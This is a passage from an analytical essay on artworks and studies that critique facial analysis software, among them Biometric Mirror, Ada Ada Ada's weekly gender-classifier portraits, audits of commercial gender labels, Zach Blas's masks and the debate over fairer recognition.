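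*Biometric Mirror* (2018), built by a team at the University of Melbourne with the city's Science Gallery, looks more like a commercial product. According to the paper *Biometric Mirror* (Wouters, Kelly and colleagues, 2019), the team started with 2,222 photographs of American adults that 1,274 people had rated from 1 to 10 for attributes such as attractiveness and aggressiveness. Each person rated about 26 photographs, so each photograph received roughly 15 ratings. Because some ratings were rare, the team merged the scale into low, average and high before training Microsoft's image classification software on the results.

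The raters knew only what the people looked like. "High aggressiveness" on the screen therefore means the software predicts that strangers would think the visitor looked aggressive. The University of Melbourne's *AI scans your data to assess your character but Biometric Mirror asks* likewise warns that the system estimates public perception and isn't a tool for psychological analysis. But the screen invited passers-by to find out "what computers know" about them, which gave a different impression.

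The software reproduced the raters' prejudices poorly. On average, when it assigned a rating, it was right 58.7% of the time (precision), and it found 53.3% of the faces that should have had that rating (recall). Wouters and colleagues describe most of the predictions as close to random. A visitor whom the mirror rated highly aggressive couldn't conclude that they were aggressive, or even that strangers would think so.

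The software also guessed age, gender and race. It sometimes got visitors' race wrong, which is not surprising, since nearly 83% of the pictures in the source database were labelled "Caucasian" and only 3% "Asian". The team deliberately kept the database's two genders and five races to show the harm such labels do. But it changed "emotional instability" to "emotional stability" because the original wording might hurt people. *Machine Learning Processes as Sources of Ambiguity* (Sivertsen, Salimbeni and colleagues, 2024) still lists "emotional instability" among the labels.

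Visitors raised a hand to consent, and the ratings then appeared one at a time, three seconds apart. The program then prompted each visitor to imagine a consequence of the rating with the highest confidence. Visitors rated aggressive had to imagine the police monitoring their movements, those rated very introverted had to imagine losing any chance of a management job, and those rated "weird" had to imagine being offered counselling. Visitors could stop at any point by covering their eyes or walking away.

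### How visitors reacted

The mirror stood near a library on the Melbourne campus for 50 days and recorded 798 sessions, of which 653 ran to the end. More people left when it showed their age (77) than at any other point, and 13 left when it showed their attractiveness. During the first three weeks, researchers spent 51 hours watching and interviewed 40 people for about six minutes each.

Most visitors had fun, laughing at their own ratings and their friends', and many photographed the screen. Several compared the results to horoscopes or phrenology. Visitors tended to lose faith in the system when it got something obvious wrong, most often their race. A man with a low rating for responsibility said he had been a carer for his disabled brother.

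A few people believed the ratings. One reasoned that they must be right because "computers are better than people at drawing such conclusions". Another denied being an introvert, then said "I mean, I am, it depends". These reactions are troubling because the ratings were nearly random, and a commercial product would not come with a notice giving the number of a counselling service, as this artwork did.

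The study is weaker evidence that the mirror changed anyone's mind. The researchers didn't measure opinions beforehand. Most of the people they interviewed associated face analysis with policing and were comfortable with it. Their concern about profiling came from the interviewer, who told them at the end that shops and recruiters used similar technology. Nobody complained through the contacts provided, but Wouters and colleagues admit that they couldn't follow up with everyone who might have been hurt. They also suspect that the people most harmed by such systems stayed away.

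A foreign supplier of face recognition wanted to include *Biometric Mirror* in its products, and three recruitment companies asked about working together. One of them emailed the team that it was interested in using the algorithm to assess applicants. The researchers had built the nearly random algorithm as a warning, and they declined because it was unreliable. They partly blame the companies' interest on foreign news reports that left out the project's critical purpose and presented it as software that could read personality from a photograph.

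### How alive is this face?

Schmieg's *Decisive Mirror* consists of a camera and a neural network behind a two-way mirror, with a display of small lights that shows through the glass. Noorderlicht says the display shows visitors, in live percentages, how "alive" they are. Other categories include "imaginariness" and, according to Grba, "one-of-themness".

A visitor rated 43% alive knows that the number is nonsense. But Schmieg could have produced an aggressiveness score with the same camera, kind of network and display, just by labelling the training pictures with a different word. That percentage would look equally precise and, like the party scores in *Smile to Vote*, would be easier to take seriously. "One-of-themness" is the cleverest of the labels because it describes the purpose of many real systems, to separate some people from the rest, without specifying who "they" are.

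A better dataset wouldn't fix the score in Schmieg's *Decisive Mirror* (2019), just as it wouldn't help with "philanthropist", and here the score has no correct value at all. Christy Lange's text on Schmieg's page about the work undersells the piece by saying that an algorithm is only as accurate as the dataset that trained it.

Schmieg had already tried this with photographs in general in *Decisive Camera*, a classifier that scores any picture as Problem, Solution, Past or Future. Schmieg's page *Decisive Camera* (2017) mentions the biases embedded in algorithmic systems among the work's subjects. Grba points out that both of Schmieg's works let people experience the limits of classification before *ImageNet Roulette* won praise for doing so. *Decisive Camera* preceded *ImageNet Roulette* by about two years but got far less attention, probably because people found a high score for "Problem"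 funny, whereas the slurs in *ImageNet Roulette*'s labels were newsworthy.

A psychologist could compare a score for aggressiveness with how often people start fights, but nobody could check a score for imaginariness. One absurd label therefore doesn't prove that every label is arbitrary. Neither *Decisive Mirror* nor *Biometric Mirror* compares its scores with anything outside the pictures and the labels that people gave them, though some researchers have tried to test such scores against outside evidence.

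### Personality scores for business graduates

*AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2025) used software to score the LinkedIn photographs of 96,909 people with business degrees from leading American universities. It scored them on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. According to Biometric Update, Alexander Kachur and colleagues developed the software with a start-up called BestFitMe. The software learned from volunteers' photographs and their answers to a questionnaire about their own personalities, whereas *Biometric Mirror* learned from strangers' opinions.

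In the original test on volunteers, the correlation between the software's scores and the questionnaires ranged from 0.14 to 0.36, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For two measures that follow bell curves and have a correlation of $r$, the chance of correctly telling which of two people scores higher is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

This gives about 54% for the worst trait and 62% for the best, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Guenzel and colleagues note that people's peers, such as co-workers, assess them only slightly better, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.41. The software's low accuracy may be due as much to the difficulty of measuring personality as to the quality of the software.

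They then compared the scores with the graduates' careers. In their first job after the degree, men in the most "desirable" fifth earned 8.4% more than men in the least desirable fifth, and the gap for women was 11.8%. The gaps shrank to 4.3% for men and 4.7% for women after the researchers allowed for race, age, attractiveness, university and features of the photograph such as blur and glasses.

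"Desirable" here means whichever combination of the five scores goes with higher pay in the same sample, so the method would find some gap even if the scores were meaningless. Judging by the spread of pay in the data, five random numbers per person would produce a gap of roughly 1% for men and 2% for women. The gaps before the adjustments are about six times as large, so the scores contain some information about pay.

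It is much less clear that the information is about personality. Gizmodo objects that none of the graduates took a personality test, so nobody knows how accurate their scores were. Guenzel and colleagues compared LinkedIn pictures with university directory photographs taken about eight years earlier and got similar scores. This shows that the software is consistent, but a score based on jaw width would also be consistent, whether or not it had anything to do with character.

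Bertillon's remark about eyesight suggests a more serious problem. If interviewers believe that certain faces look conscientious and hire those people for better jobs, the scores will predict pay even if those people are no more conscientious than anyone else. The study allows for attractiveness, but a face can look reliable without being attractive. Guenzel and colleagues list other people's reactions as one of three possible links between faces and personality, along with genes and hormones, and leave the explanation to other researchers. The pay figures are a data company's estimates, based on job title, employer, location and seniority. The study therefore shows mostly that graduates with certain faces get certain jobs, which would also happen in a prejudiced labour market.

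The McGill Office for Science and Society's *When AI Looks Into Your Face, It Spits Out Dangerous Nonsense* rejects the whole field as physiognomy revived by "fatally flawed research". Its writer tried an app that labelled him a "bear" and linked his square jaw to long-term commitment. The graduate study is much more careful, and calling it nonsense ignores correlations that chance doesn't explain. But a tool with a correlation of 0.2 would rank two applicants correctly 56% of the time, which makes its ranking a poor reason to reject either of them.

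Guenzel and colleagues, economists who found such software useful, write that they don't advocate using it in hiring. They point out that a programmer could adjust it to give equal results to each race and gender, but that a harder question would remain, because within a group, such as white men, it would still reject some people for the faces they were born with. Someone who had worked hard to become more reliable might get no credit for it, since his face would not have changed. This illustrates the difference between uneven accuracy and category prejudice.

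The researchers seem to have changed their position on hiring. In the summary of the 2025 version, they called the scores "suitable for wide adoption in academic research and hiring processes", despite the disclaimer inside the paper. In the summary of the 2026 version, Guenzel and colleagues recommend the scores only for research and describe industry's growing use of them as an ethical concern.

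### What European law bans

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some of these uses. Since 2 February 2025, employers and schools may not use software that infers people's emotions from their faces or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act also bans biometric systems that sort individuals to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It also bans using only a profile or an assessment of someone's personality to predict that they will commit a crime.

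A real polling booth that worked like *Smile to Vote* would break the Act's ban on inferring political opinions. Police would probably break the Act too if they judged someone likely to commit a crime from an aggressiveness score alone. A recruiter who scored applicants' faces for conscientiousness would not clearly break any of these bans, because conscientiousness is not an emotion and isn't on the list of traits that software may not infer. But the Act classes recruitment software as "high-risk", so its makers must test and document it and allow for human oversight.

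In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. These rules are the part of the Act that most clearly covers personality scores in hiring. The Commission did not propose lifting the bans on emotion recognition or biometric categorisation.

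## Ada Ada Ada's test of gender recognition

The Danish artist Ada Ada Ada, a trans woman, uses pictures of herself to test programs that guess gender from a face. Since late 2021 she has photographed herself naked from the waist up every week of her transition, and she publishes the gender that several programs assign to her. Audits such as Gender Shades checked the programs' guesses against labels assigned by annotators, while she can check them against her own knowledge of her gender. Companies have sold such programs for years, and the AI Act does not include gender in its list of traits that software may not infer from a face.

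### A portrait every Thursday

Ada Ada Ada began *in transitu* to find out when Instagram, which lets men show their nipples but mostly forbids women to, would start treating her body as a woman's. In her statement about the work, also titled *in transitu*, she says she added the gender classifiers after ten weeks, while she and her followers waited for Instagram to censor her. In *Performing Profiling*, Pold (2024) names five of the classifiers: the commercial services of Microsoft, Amazon, Clarifai and Face++, and face-api.js, a free software library.

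Pold gives the start as both November and December 2021, but the artist's numbering of her portraits suggests December. Instagram removed no. 70 on 30 March 2023. If she posted it that day and had never missed a week, she posted no. 1 on Thursday 2 December 2021. Pold's shorter essay, *How to face face recognition?*, also describes her as posting every Thursday since December. At one a week, the series would have passed 200 pictures in autumn 2025.

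Ada Ada Ada publishes the results picture by picture. Pold gives no totals, reporting only that the services often label the artist female, and that their results usually differ from one another and change from week to week. Ada Ada Ada has said that Face++ differs most from the others, and takes this as a sign that the technology depends on culture. This is weak evidence, though, because one of the five programs has to differ most.

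Under no. 51, from 2022, she joked that short hair seemed to mean male, long hair female, and long hair on one side 50% of each. She may have been wrong, since an earlier study by Muthukumar and colleagues found that hair length didn't predict how accurately such software classified gender, whereas the eyes, cheeks and lips did. Her later experience with make-up fits that finding better, but she could test it properly by taking two portraits on the same evening, one with lipstick and one without.

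### When Instagram takes a picture down

Instagram's nudity rule has exceptions for breastfeeding, childbirth, health and protest, according to PinkNews' *Trans artist posts topless photos to test Instagram’s rules on ‘female nipples’* (2024). Otherwise, whoever enforces the rule has to decide whether a nipple is female before deciding whether it is nudity. Either decision is bad for a trans woman. If the platform leaves her picture up, it may have taken her for a man, and if it removes the picture, it has accepted her as a woman by censoring her.

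The first portrait that Instagram removed showed Ada Ada Ada making a kissing face and squeezing her breasts together. Instagram restored it on 5 April 2023 without explanation. It also removed a portrait in which a bra left her nipples partly visible and another in which she was holding a novel, but it left up one in which she wore nipple clamps. PinkNews reports that removals became more frequent as her transition went on.

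Instagram may have first removed a picture because it decided that her nipples were female, or because the pose could have counted as sexual. 404 Media's *When Does Instagram Decide a Nipple Becomes Female?* favors the first explanation but acknowledges that nobody outside the company knows why the picture was removed or whether a person or a program flagged it. The later rise in removals is also hard to interpret, because her poses changed along with her body. Pold writes that her early portraits were fairly neutral and that she began varying her clothes, lighting and manner after the first removal.

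A picture that stays up is no easier to interpret than one Instagram removes. Ada Ada Ada told Lauritzen (2026) that the work is a protest, and a moderator who saw a woman's nipples could leave the picture up for that reason. She also said that removals were still inconsistent, and called this proof of how little control Meta, Instagram's owner, has over its own rules.

The five classifiers can't explain Instagram's decisions, because there is no sign that Instagram uses them. A person's chest should also have little effect on programs that analyse faces. A moderation system might not need a gender label. The Pulitzer Center describes how two *Guardian* journalists ran hundreds of photographs of men and women in underwear, exercising or having medical tests through AI tools that score how "racy" a picture is. The tools gave pictures of women higher scores than comparable pictures of men.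 A platform that hides pictures above a certain score would therefore hide more pictures of women than of men, even if its software never recorded anyone's gender.

### What one body can show

When five programs that can answer only "male" or "female" split three to two over the same portrait, at least two of them are wrong. Their disagreement is useful evidence because a sceptic can see that something has failed without accepting any particular definition of gender. The same is true when one program answers "female" one week and "male" the next, since hormones don't change a face much in a week.

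Clarifai calls its feature "gender appearance" and returns "masculine" or "feminine", so a change of make-up could properly change its answer. This is a partial defence, but it makes the label much less useful to a customer who wants to know how many women visited a shop.

Ada Ada Ada is a woman, so every "male" label is an error by her own account, and anyone could calculate how often each program gets her wrong. That figure would not be an error rate for trans women in general. Suppose a program labelled 87 out of every 100 trans women correctly in every picture and the other 13 incorrectly in every picture. Two hundred pictures of one woman would then give an error rate of either 0% or 100%, not 13%. Estimating the rate for trans women would require pictures of more people, not more Thursday pictures of her.

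The series also can't easily separate changes in her from changes in the software, which companies update without asking their customers. It would help to run the first portraits through the current versions, and to take weekly portraits of a cisgender volunteer, someone whose gender matches the one assigned at birth, in the same bedroom. If the programs' gender classifications of the volunteer changed as often, that would suggest the fault affects everybody.

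### Seven hashtags and two labels

An audit published two years before the first portrait had the many people that *in transitu* lacks. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, collected 2,450 public photographs from Instagram, 350 for each of seven hashtags that people had put on their own pictures. They kept only clear pictures of a single face and ran them through commercial services. These are the shares that each service labelled correctly, counting trans women as female and trans men as male:

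| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99.4% | 95.1% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| #man | 95.4% | 98.3% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| #transwoman | 90.6% | 77.4% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 87.3% |
| #transman | 61.7% | 76.0% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 70.5% |
| #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The services mislabelled almost 30% of the trans men's pictures, compared with about 2% of those tagged #man or #woman. Microsoft, which had nearly closed the gap for darker-skinned women by August 2018, still got more than a quarter of the trans men wrong. Its perfect score for women is based on only 100 pictures in the published table, while the other percentages are based on 350. The zeros in the last row were inevitable because the services could return only two labels, so they could not correctly label someone who is neither a man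 nor a woman.

Scheuerman and colleagues suggest that trans men did worst because the companies' training pictures of men were less varied than those of women. The table suggests another explanation, that some services favour "female" in doubtful cases. Amazon did 4 points better on #woman than on #man, and 29 points better on trans women than on trans men. For IBM the two differences are 1 and 23 points, and for Microsoft less than 1 and 14. Clarifai, the only service that did better on #man, had almost no gap between trans women and trans men. Four services are too few to prove this explanation, but if it's right, a company could improve its figure for trans men by having its service answer "male" more readily, which would misclassify more trans women.

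The hashtags are only a rough guide to who was in the pictures. Scheuerman and colleagues note that many trans men call themselves simply men, so some of them may be under #man. People who tag a picture #transman may also be earlier in their transition than those who don't, in which case the results would overstate the services' error rate for trans men in general. This is very unlikely to explain the whole gap, and the errors still affect those who use the tag.

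Microsoft's service mislabelled a bearded trans man who was holding up a syringe, presumably of testosterone. Amazon's service labelled a shirtless trans man female although the scars from his chest surgery were visible, while the other services labelled him male. Three services mislabelled a trans woman who had written that she spent an hour getting ready and was still called "sir" in a shop.

A developer who kept only the winning label also couldn't see how uncertain the classification was. Because the two labels' scores add up to 1, the winning label can't score below 0.5, and Scheuerman and colleagues never found one that did. Clarifai scored a young woman beside a statue 0.500002 for female, almost the same as its score for the other label.

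### Researchers who thought gender couldn't change

The two labels came from the research behind the products. For *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018), University of Washington researcher Os Keyes reviewed how studies of gender recognition and human-computer interaction treated gender. According to Vice, the review covered 58 papers from about 30 years of facial recognition research. More than 90% treated gender as binary, and more than 70% treated it as unchangeable. Of the papers specifically about gender, more than 80% treated it as purely physical.

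Assuming that gender is physical makes the engineering easier because a photograph can then serve as a measurement of it. Assuming that it never changes also helps, since one label per person is then enough for a whole dataset, but a series like *in transitu* couldn't exist if that were true. Testing may not expose these assumptions as wrong, because annotators who label a test set by looking at the faces can mistake a trans man for a woman just as the program does. Scheuerman and colleagues could detect such errors only because they used labels that people had chosen for themselves.

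Keyes counted what researchers wrote, which doesn't prove what companies sold. In their audit a year later, Scheuerman and colleagues first examined ten commercial services. Eight of them classified gender, and all eight used two categories.

### Whether more labels would help

Adding a third label would improve on an accuracy of zero for non-binary people, but it could also increase the number of people wronged by the program. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people, 100 are non-binary, and the program correctly labels 70 of them but also labels 3% of everyone else non-binary. The error rate for non-binary people falls from 100% to 30%. But the program now calls 297 men and women non-binary, so fewer than one in five of the people given that label are non-binary, and the number of people wronged by a missing or misapplied label rises from 100 to 327.

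Better software would reduce the 297 only if non-binary people looked different from everyone else, and they have no particular look. The third label would most likely end up meaning "androgynous", and the software would still label a bearded non-binary person male. Adding labels therefore reduces some errors but keeps the assumption that caused them, that a stranger can read gender from a face.

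More training pictures of trans men and women are more likely to help those two groups, whom the existing labels do describe, but someone has to collect the pictures. Pold points out that people already gather transition photographs to teach software to recognise trans people, which is dangerous where being trans is illegal. Ada Ada Ada's weekly portraits, which are labelled with the date and her number of weeks on hormones, would suit that purpose well. She agreed to publish them, but that doesn't limit how others use them.

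Scheuerman and colleagues prefer to drop gender and label what is visible. A cosmetics company wants to reach people who wear make-up, so the label "make-up" would serve it better than "female" and would include men who wear it. This works for advertising, but less well if the developer treats "make-up" as another word for "woman". Some of the services' existing labels, such as IBM's "women's shorts", already assign a gender to clothes.

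Scheuerman and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring gender can leave a bias against women undetected, and that a correct label might please a trans person who is used to wrong ones. But auditors can check for that bias by asking the people in a test set for their gender, without using software to guess it. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) likewise treats gender as a matter of self-identification, and criticises earlier technical fixes for neglecting the relationship between the user and the system. Letting users correct an app's guess is an improvement, but if the app is going to ask them anyway, the guess seems unnecessary.

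### Drag performers in the training pictures

Ada Ada Ada changes only what she shows the classifiers. Jake Elwes, who began the *Zizi Project* in 2019, intervenes earlier, by adding pictures of drag performers to the training set of the image generator StyleGAN. Liu, Chen and colleagues write in *Artism* (2025) that the generated faces dissolve, and interpret this as showing that training data carry biases about what is normal.

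The dissolving faces alone can't establish that, because a generator partly retrained on any unfamiliar pictures may produce strange mixtures. *Zizi* does show that the faces a generator produces depend on whose faces it was trained on, and that an artist can change them. It also avoids the question of which label is right, since a generator doesn't have to label anyone male or female. Scheuerman and colleagues found a photograph of a man in drag that IBM's service labelled female and Microsoft's labelled male, and it isn't obvious which label a better classifier should have given.

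For a 2024 video, Ada Ada Ada similarly used deliberately wrong settings to train a model on the *in transitu* portraits. In the video, a mouth opens along an arm.

### Who still offers gender labels

Amazon and Clarifai still returned gender labels in tests published in February 2025. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) found both services less accurate on people with Down syndrome than on a comparison group, by about 7% for one and 4% for the other. Those tests are nearly two years old, so they are only indirect evidence that the labels are still sold in late 2026. Google's service already had no gender classifier in 2019.

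Microsoft took longer to withdraw its gender detection than it had announced. Existing customers were supposed to lose access by 30 June 2023, but 404 Media's *Microsoft Provided Gender Detection AI on Accident* reports that an error left some with access. Ada Ada Ada was one of them and kept collecting Microsoft's labels until the journalists asked the company about them. She discovered the error only because she was still submitting a picture every week, and no accuracy audit would have revealed it.

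Microsoft had also decided in 2022 to keep the technology in its own accessibility tools, such as Seeing AI, according to Fortune (2022). This is probably the best case for a gender label, because a blind user may want the same first impression that a sighted person gets. The label would still be only an impression, and "a person with long hair and a beard" would give the user more information than "male".

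Withdrawing a gender classifier from sale also no longer prevents developers from classifying people by gender. They can give a vision-language model only the labels "man" and "woman" and get much the same two-label test that Scheuerman and colleagues ran in 2019.

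## Zach Blas's masks and the case against fairer recognition

Ada Ada Ada shows software her face every week and records what it gets wrong. The American artist Zach Blas made masks that he says software can't recognize as faces. He objects to machines reading faces at all, so a more accurate program wouldn't satisfy him. Some critics of facial recognition go further and ask whether anyone should want it to work equally well on everyone.

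### Four masks made from many faces

As Blas explains in *Facial Weaponization Suite*, his website's page on the series (2012–14), he ran workshops and combined the participants' facial data into "collective masks". Gray Area's *Facial Weaponization Suite*, an arts organisation's text on the work, reports that he scanned people with a Kinect, the motion sensor of a Microsoft games console. Each mask has its own subject:

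| Mask | Subject |
|---|---|
| Los Angeles, October 2012 | Studies that claim to tell sexual orientation from faces |
| San Diego, May 2013 | Blackness, including the failure to detect dark skin |
| New York, November 2013 | Feminism and concealment, with French laws on the veil |
| Mexico City, May 2014 | Biometric security at the border between Mexico and the United States |

Blas layered the scans by hand in a 3D modelling program instead of using an algorithm to merge them. In *Adjust Opacity*, a conversation with the artist Jacolby Satterwhite, Blas says he never wanted an average, because it might look like a "normal" face. Francis Galton had blended portraits of convicts to find a criminal type, but Blas's blend of queer men's face scans produced a shape that nobody could take for a type. Chayka (2014) describes the masks as bulbous, brightly coloured plastic with little resemblance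 to a human face.

The San Diego mask is the most ambivalent. Blas calls software's inability to detect dark skin racist, but the mask also refers to the black clothing of militant protest and to black as a colour that hides information. According to Sonic Acts, an Amsterdam festival, he gave the example of a photograph in which software missed a Black man's face but found the white woman's face printed on his T-shirt. Joy Buolamwini put on a white mask so that a webcam would detect her, whereas people wear Blas's masks to avoid detection.

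The masks would make poor disguises, since people on the street would stare at the wearer. Blas compares them to the masks of Pussy Riot and the Zapatistas, which make protesters look like one group. He borrows the idea of a right to "opacity" from the Caribbean philosopher Édouard Glissant, who argued that people should accept differences in others without having to define them. Satterwhite objected, saying he had thought transparency would be better. Blas answered that minorities usually ask the state to see them, hoping this will bring equality, whereas the masks let people be visible to one another but not to the state.

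### Reading sexual orientation from a photograph

The Los Angeles mask is called *Fag Face Mask*, after an insult Blas heard as a child. According to Chayka, it was inspired by a 2008 Tufts University study in which volunteers saw small crops of faces in quick succession and judged each person's sexuality. People made these judgments, although Blas's phrase "rapid facial recognition techniques" makes the study sound like a test of software.

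In autumn 2017, five years after the mask, a study by two Stanford researchers on using software to predict sexual orientation from photographs reached the cover of *The Economist*. Two large gay rights organisations called the study "junk science". The study, *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* (Wang and Kosinski, 2018), used 35,326 pictures from public profiles on an American dating site. It measured how often the software could pick out the gay person from a pair of the same sex, one gay and one straight, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

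| Judge | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People, one photograph | 61% | 54% |
| Software, one photograph | 81% | 71% |
| Software, five photographs | 91% | 83% |

Software that picks out the gay man in 81% of pairs of one gay and one straight man would still make many mistakes in a crowd. Suppose that 5% of men are gay, that the scores of gay and straight men follow bell curves of the same width, and that the software flags everyone above the midpoint between the two averages. It would then flag about 73% of gay men and 27% of straight men. Among 1,000 men, it would flag 37 gay men and 254 straight ones, so about seven out of eight flagged men would be straight.

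Wang and Kosinski thought the software relied mainly on the shape of the face. They described gay men as having narrower jaws and longer noses, and lesbians as having the reverse. They suggested that hormones during development caused these differences. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, suspected that the software relied on grooming and photographic style instead. With Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov, he added questions about glasses and eyeshadow to a large survey of Americans.

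In *Who Are We Now*, Agüera y Arcas gives a simple rule for guessing which of two women is straight: choose the one who wears eyeshadow, or toss a coin if both or neither do. The rule is right 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, on topics such as lipstick, hair length and outdoor work, raises this to 70%, compared with the software's 71%. The similar accuracy doesn't prove that the software used the same clues, and the example covers only women, for whom the software was less accurate than for men.

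The figures for men are harder to explain by glasses or eyeshadow. *A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019) notes that in Wang and Kosinski's data the outline of the face alone scored 75% for men. Camera angle might explain this result. Agüera y Arcas cites a study of the dating app Tinder in which men were more than twice as likely as women to photograph themselves from below, which makes the chin look larger and the nose shorter. Women more often held the camera above their heads, which makes the jaw look smaller. He argues that people looking for a partner of the same sex shoot from nearer eye level, so gay men's jaws look smaller than straight men's even if they aren't.

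*Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang's reply to critics, last updated in 2022, cites two successful replications with independently collected data. These are good evidence that the pattern is real, but they don't settle its cause, because a second set of photographs that people chose for themselves may reflect the same habits. Leuner also raises angle, make-up and glasses as possible causes. Wang and Kosinski had tried Facebook pictures as well as dating profiles, but many Facebook pictures are selfies too. In an early study of human judges, accuracy was about 58% on pictures that men had posted of themselves and 52% on pictures posted by their friends. That drop supports Agüera y Arcas's explanation, but the study tested people, who may miss clues that software finds.

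Blas's three-dimensional scanning method records the shape of a jaw whatever the camera angle, so comparing average scans of gay and straight men would have been a fair test of the claim about face shape. But he scanned only one group and deliberately avoided an average, so *Fag Face Mask* is a rejection of the question and provides no evidence either way.

Settling the cause wouldn't remove the danger, because software can identify some gay men even if it relies on their glasses and selfie angles. Agüera y Arcas counted 67 countries where homosexuality was a crime in 2022, and police there would have no reason to care whether the software had detected the effects of hormones or fashion. Straight men wrongly flagged as gay would also be in danger. In *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) object that such studies remove the social context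 from something social. Blas had made a similar objection with his plastic masks six years earlier.

### A measurement in metal

Blas calls his next series, *Face Cages* (2014–16), a dystopian counterpart to the masks. He explains on his page about the work that he and three other queer artists, micha cárdenas, Elle Mehrmand and Paul Mpagi Sepuya, generated diagrams of their own faces like those that face recognition software displays. They had the diagrams made in metal and wore them on camera. Blas compares the cages to handcuffs, prison bars and the torture devices of American slavery.

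In *Caged by Data*, Wevers (2023) describes seeing three of the four videos in a dark room in Amsterdam. She took them for photographs until the faces blinked. The bars pressed into the skin and held the rest of each face still. Wevers found the bars much harder to look at than the thin green and blue lines on a screen.

Blas says the cages are extremely painful to wear, even though each follows the wearer's own measurements and should fit. This is at least partly because the diagram records only a few points, such as the corners of the eyes, and joins them with straight lines. A cheek curves outwards between two such points, so a straight bar joining them presses into it.

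The cages vividly show that a faceprint discards most of a face, but that doesn't make it a bad measurement. A shoe size also leaves out nearly everything about a foot. Face matching software only needs enough detail to tell people apart. Whether that hurts anyone depends on how people use the match, which the artists' bruises can't show.

Blas's account of *Face Cages* also seems to conflict with his masks. He complains that biometric machines fail to recognise people, for instance that fingerprint readers can't read some Asian women's hands and that cataracts interfere with iris scans. In the masks, he treats the same failure as freedom. Both views can be right because the situations differ. A traveller at an automatic passport gate wants the machine to verify her, and if it fails, she is delayed or questioned. But a person in a crowd hasn't asked to take part in a search and loses nothing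 if the camera misses her. Software that recognised dark-skinned people better would help them at the gate but also make more of them identifiable in a crowd.

### Whom better recognition would serve

Nabil Hassein, a software developer and organiser in Brooklyn, had heard Buolamwini tell the story of her white mask, and sympathised. But in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, Hassein (2017) asks who would benefit if software could reliably identify Black people, given who owns the cameras. Police in Baltimore had used face recognition to identify people who took part in the uprising after Freddie Gray's death. Hassein, who wants to abolish police and prisons, expects no technology in police hands to benefit Black people, so he sees no reason to help improve it.

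Suppose police search for 1,000 protesters, all of whom have a driving licence photograph in the database. An old program names 700 of them correctly, names the wrong person 50 times and finds no match for the rest. A new one names 980 correctly and gets only 2 wrong. The new program spares 48 people a false accusation and identifies 280 more protesters to the police. An auditor would count both changes as improvements, but Hassein would regard the 280 additional identifications as the main harm.

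His essay is less convincing about the effects of inaccuracy. He hopes that Black people might gain "some temporary advantages" by remaining hard for the software to read. That could be true where software fails to detect a face. For police searches, NIST's mugshot results suggest otherwise, since poor software did little to hide Black Americans and produced more false matches for them.

Hassein also suggests demanding that police be forbidden to use "such unreliable surveillance technologies". This argument is risky for someone with his views, because a supplier could answer the objection with a more reliable product.

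Others have taken up his main argument. *AI and Blackness* (2021) warns that making these systems fairer may only intensify the routine surveillance of Black people. When Google set out to collect images of darker-skinned faces, the campaigner Malkia Cyril said in MediaJustice's *Google reportedly targeted people with dark skin to improve facial recognition* that nobody should aim to make the technology easier to use against people of colour.

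Collecting the extra faces can also do harm. The AI Now Institute, a research group, says that people gathering face scans approached Black homeless people in Los Angeles and Atlanta and paid them with five-dollar Starbucks gift cards. Paying people is better than scraping their photographs from Flickr, but consent is doubtful when the person offered five dollars is homeless. The institute uses the scholar Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor's term "predatory inclusion" for schemes that include a group and leave it worse off.

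Lyons had similar doubts about what better labels could achieve. Heynen (2020), in *Biometric Aesthetics*, challenges the scientific basis of biometrics and says he isn't calling for reform.

*Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) takes this furthest. It argues that the main harm is turning a face into a point in a mathematical space and treating distance in that space as identity. A perfectly accurate system would do this too, so the essay calls for refusing to base "rights, access, and belonging" on such measurements. It makes the argument of *Face Cages* in philosophical terms and has the same weakness. A phone that unlocks for its owner also turns a face into numbers, and Agüera y Arcas sees nothing sinister in that. If the numbers themselves were the harm, unlocking the phone would be as bad as a police search, which is hard to believe. Hassein's argument is stronger because he objects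 to what police do with the match.

### Why the errors still matter

Supporters of fairer recognition can reply that false identifications of people of colour have already led to wrongful arrests, and to charges as serious as murder (University at Buffalo, 2024). Abolishing police face search would have prevented those arrests, and a lower false match rate might have done so too. Where the local force has already bought the software and has no plans to give it up, only the lower rate is available. In the invented example, Hassein can object to the 280 extra protesters, but he would still have to explain to the 48 people why they should wait.

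Refusing facial recognition also has a drawback for people who want the technology to work. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* acknowledges that supporters cite missing children, violent crime and terrorism. Finding a missing child does some good no matter who owns the camera, but this better supports a narrow power to search than the scanning of every crowd.

Measuring a system's errors doesn't commit anyone to fixing it. Error rates were part of the American case against Rite Aid and the campaign against sales to police, both of which led to limits on use. The explainer *Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies* (2020) cites Portland's ban that September, which *Popular Mechanics* called the strictest in the United States. Britain's data protection regulator could also question the Home Office about a measured gap in error rates. A complaint about points in a mathematical space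 would have been harder to pursue.

The people who measure bias and the people who reject the technology therefore need each other more than their essays suggest, but an argument based on errors no longer applies once the errors are fixed. A city that bans face search only because it is unreliable will have to reconsider when a vendor offers one of the algorithms in which NIST could detect no gap. A lasting ban needs a reason that would hold even if the software never made a mistake. The European Union's ban on inferring sexual orientation from biometric data meets that test, because it applies whether the software is right 81% of the time or always.

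## What the artworks changed and why critics doubt them

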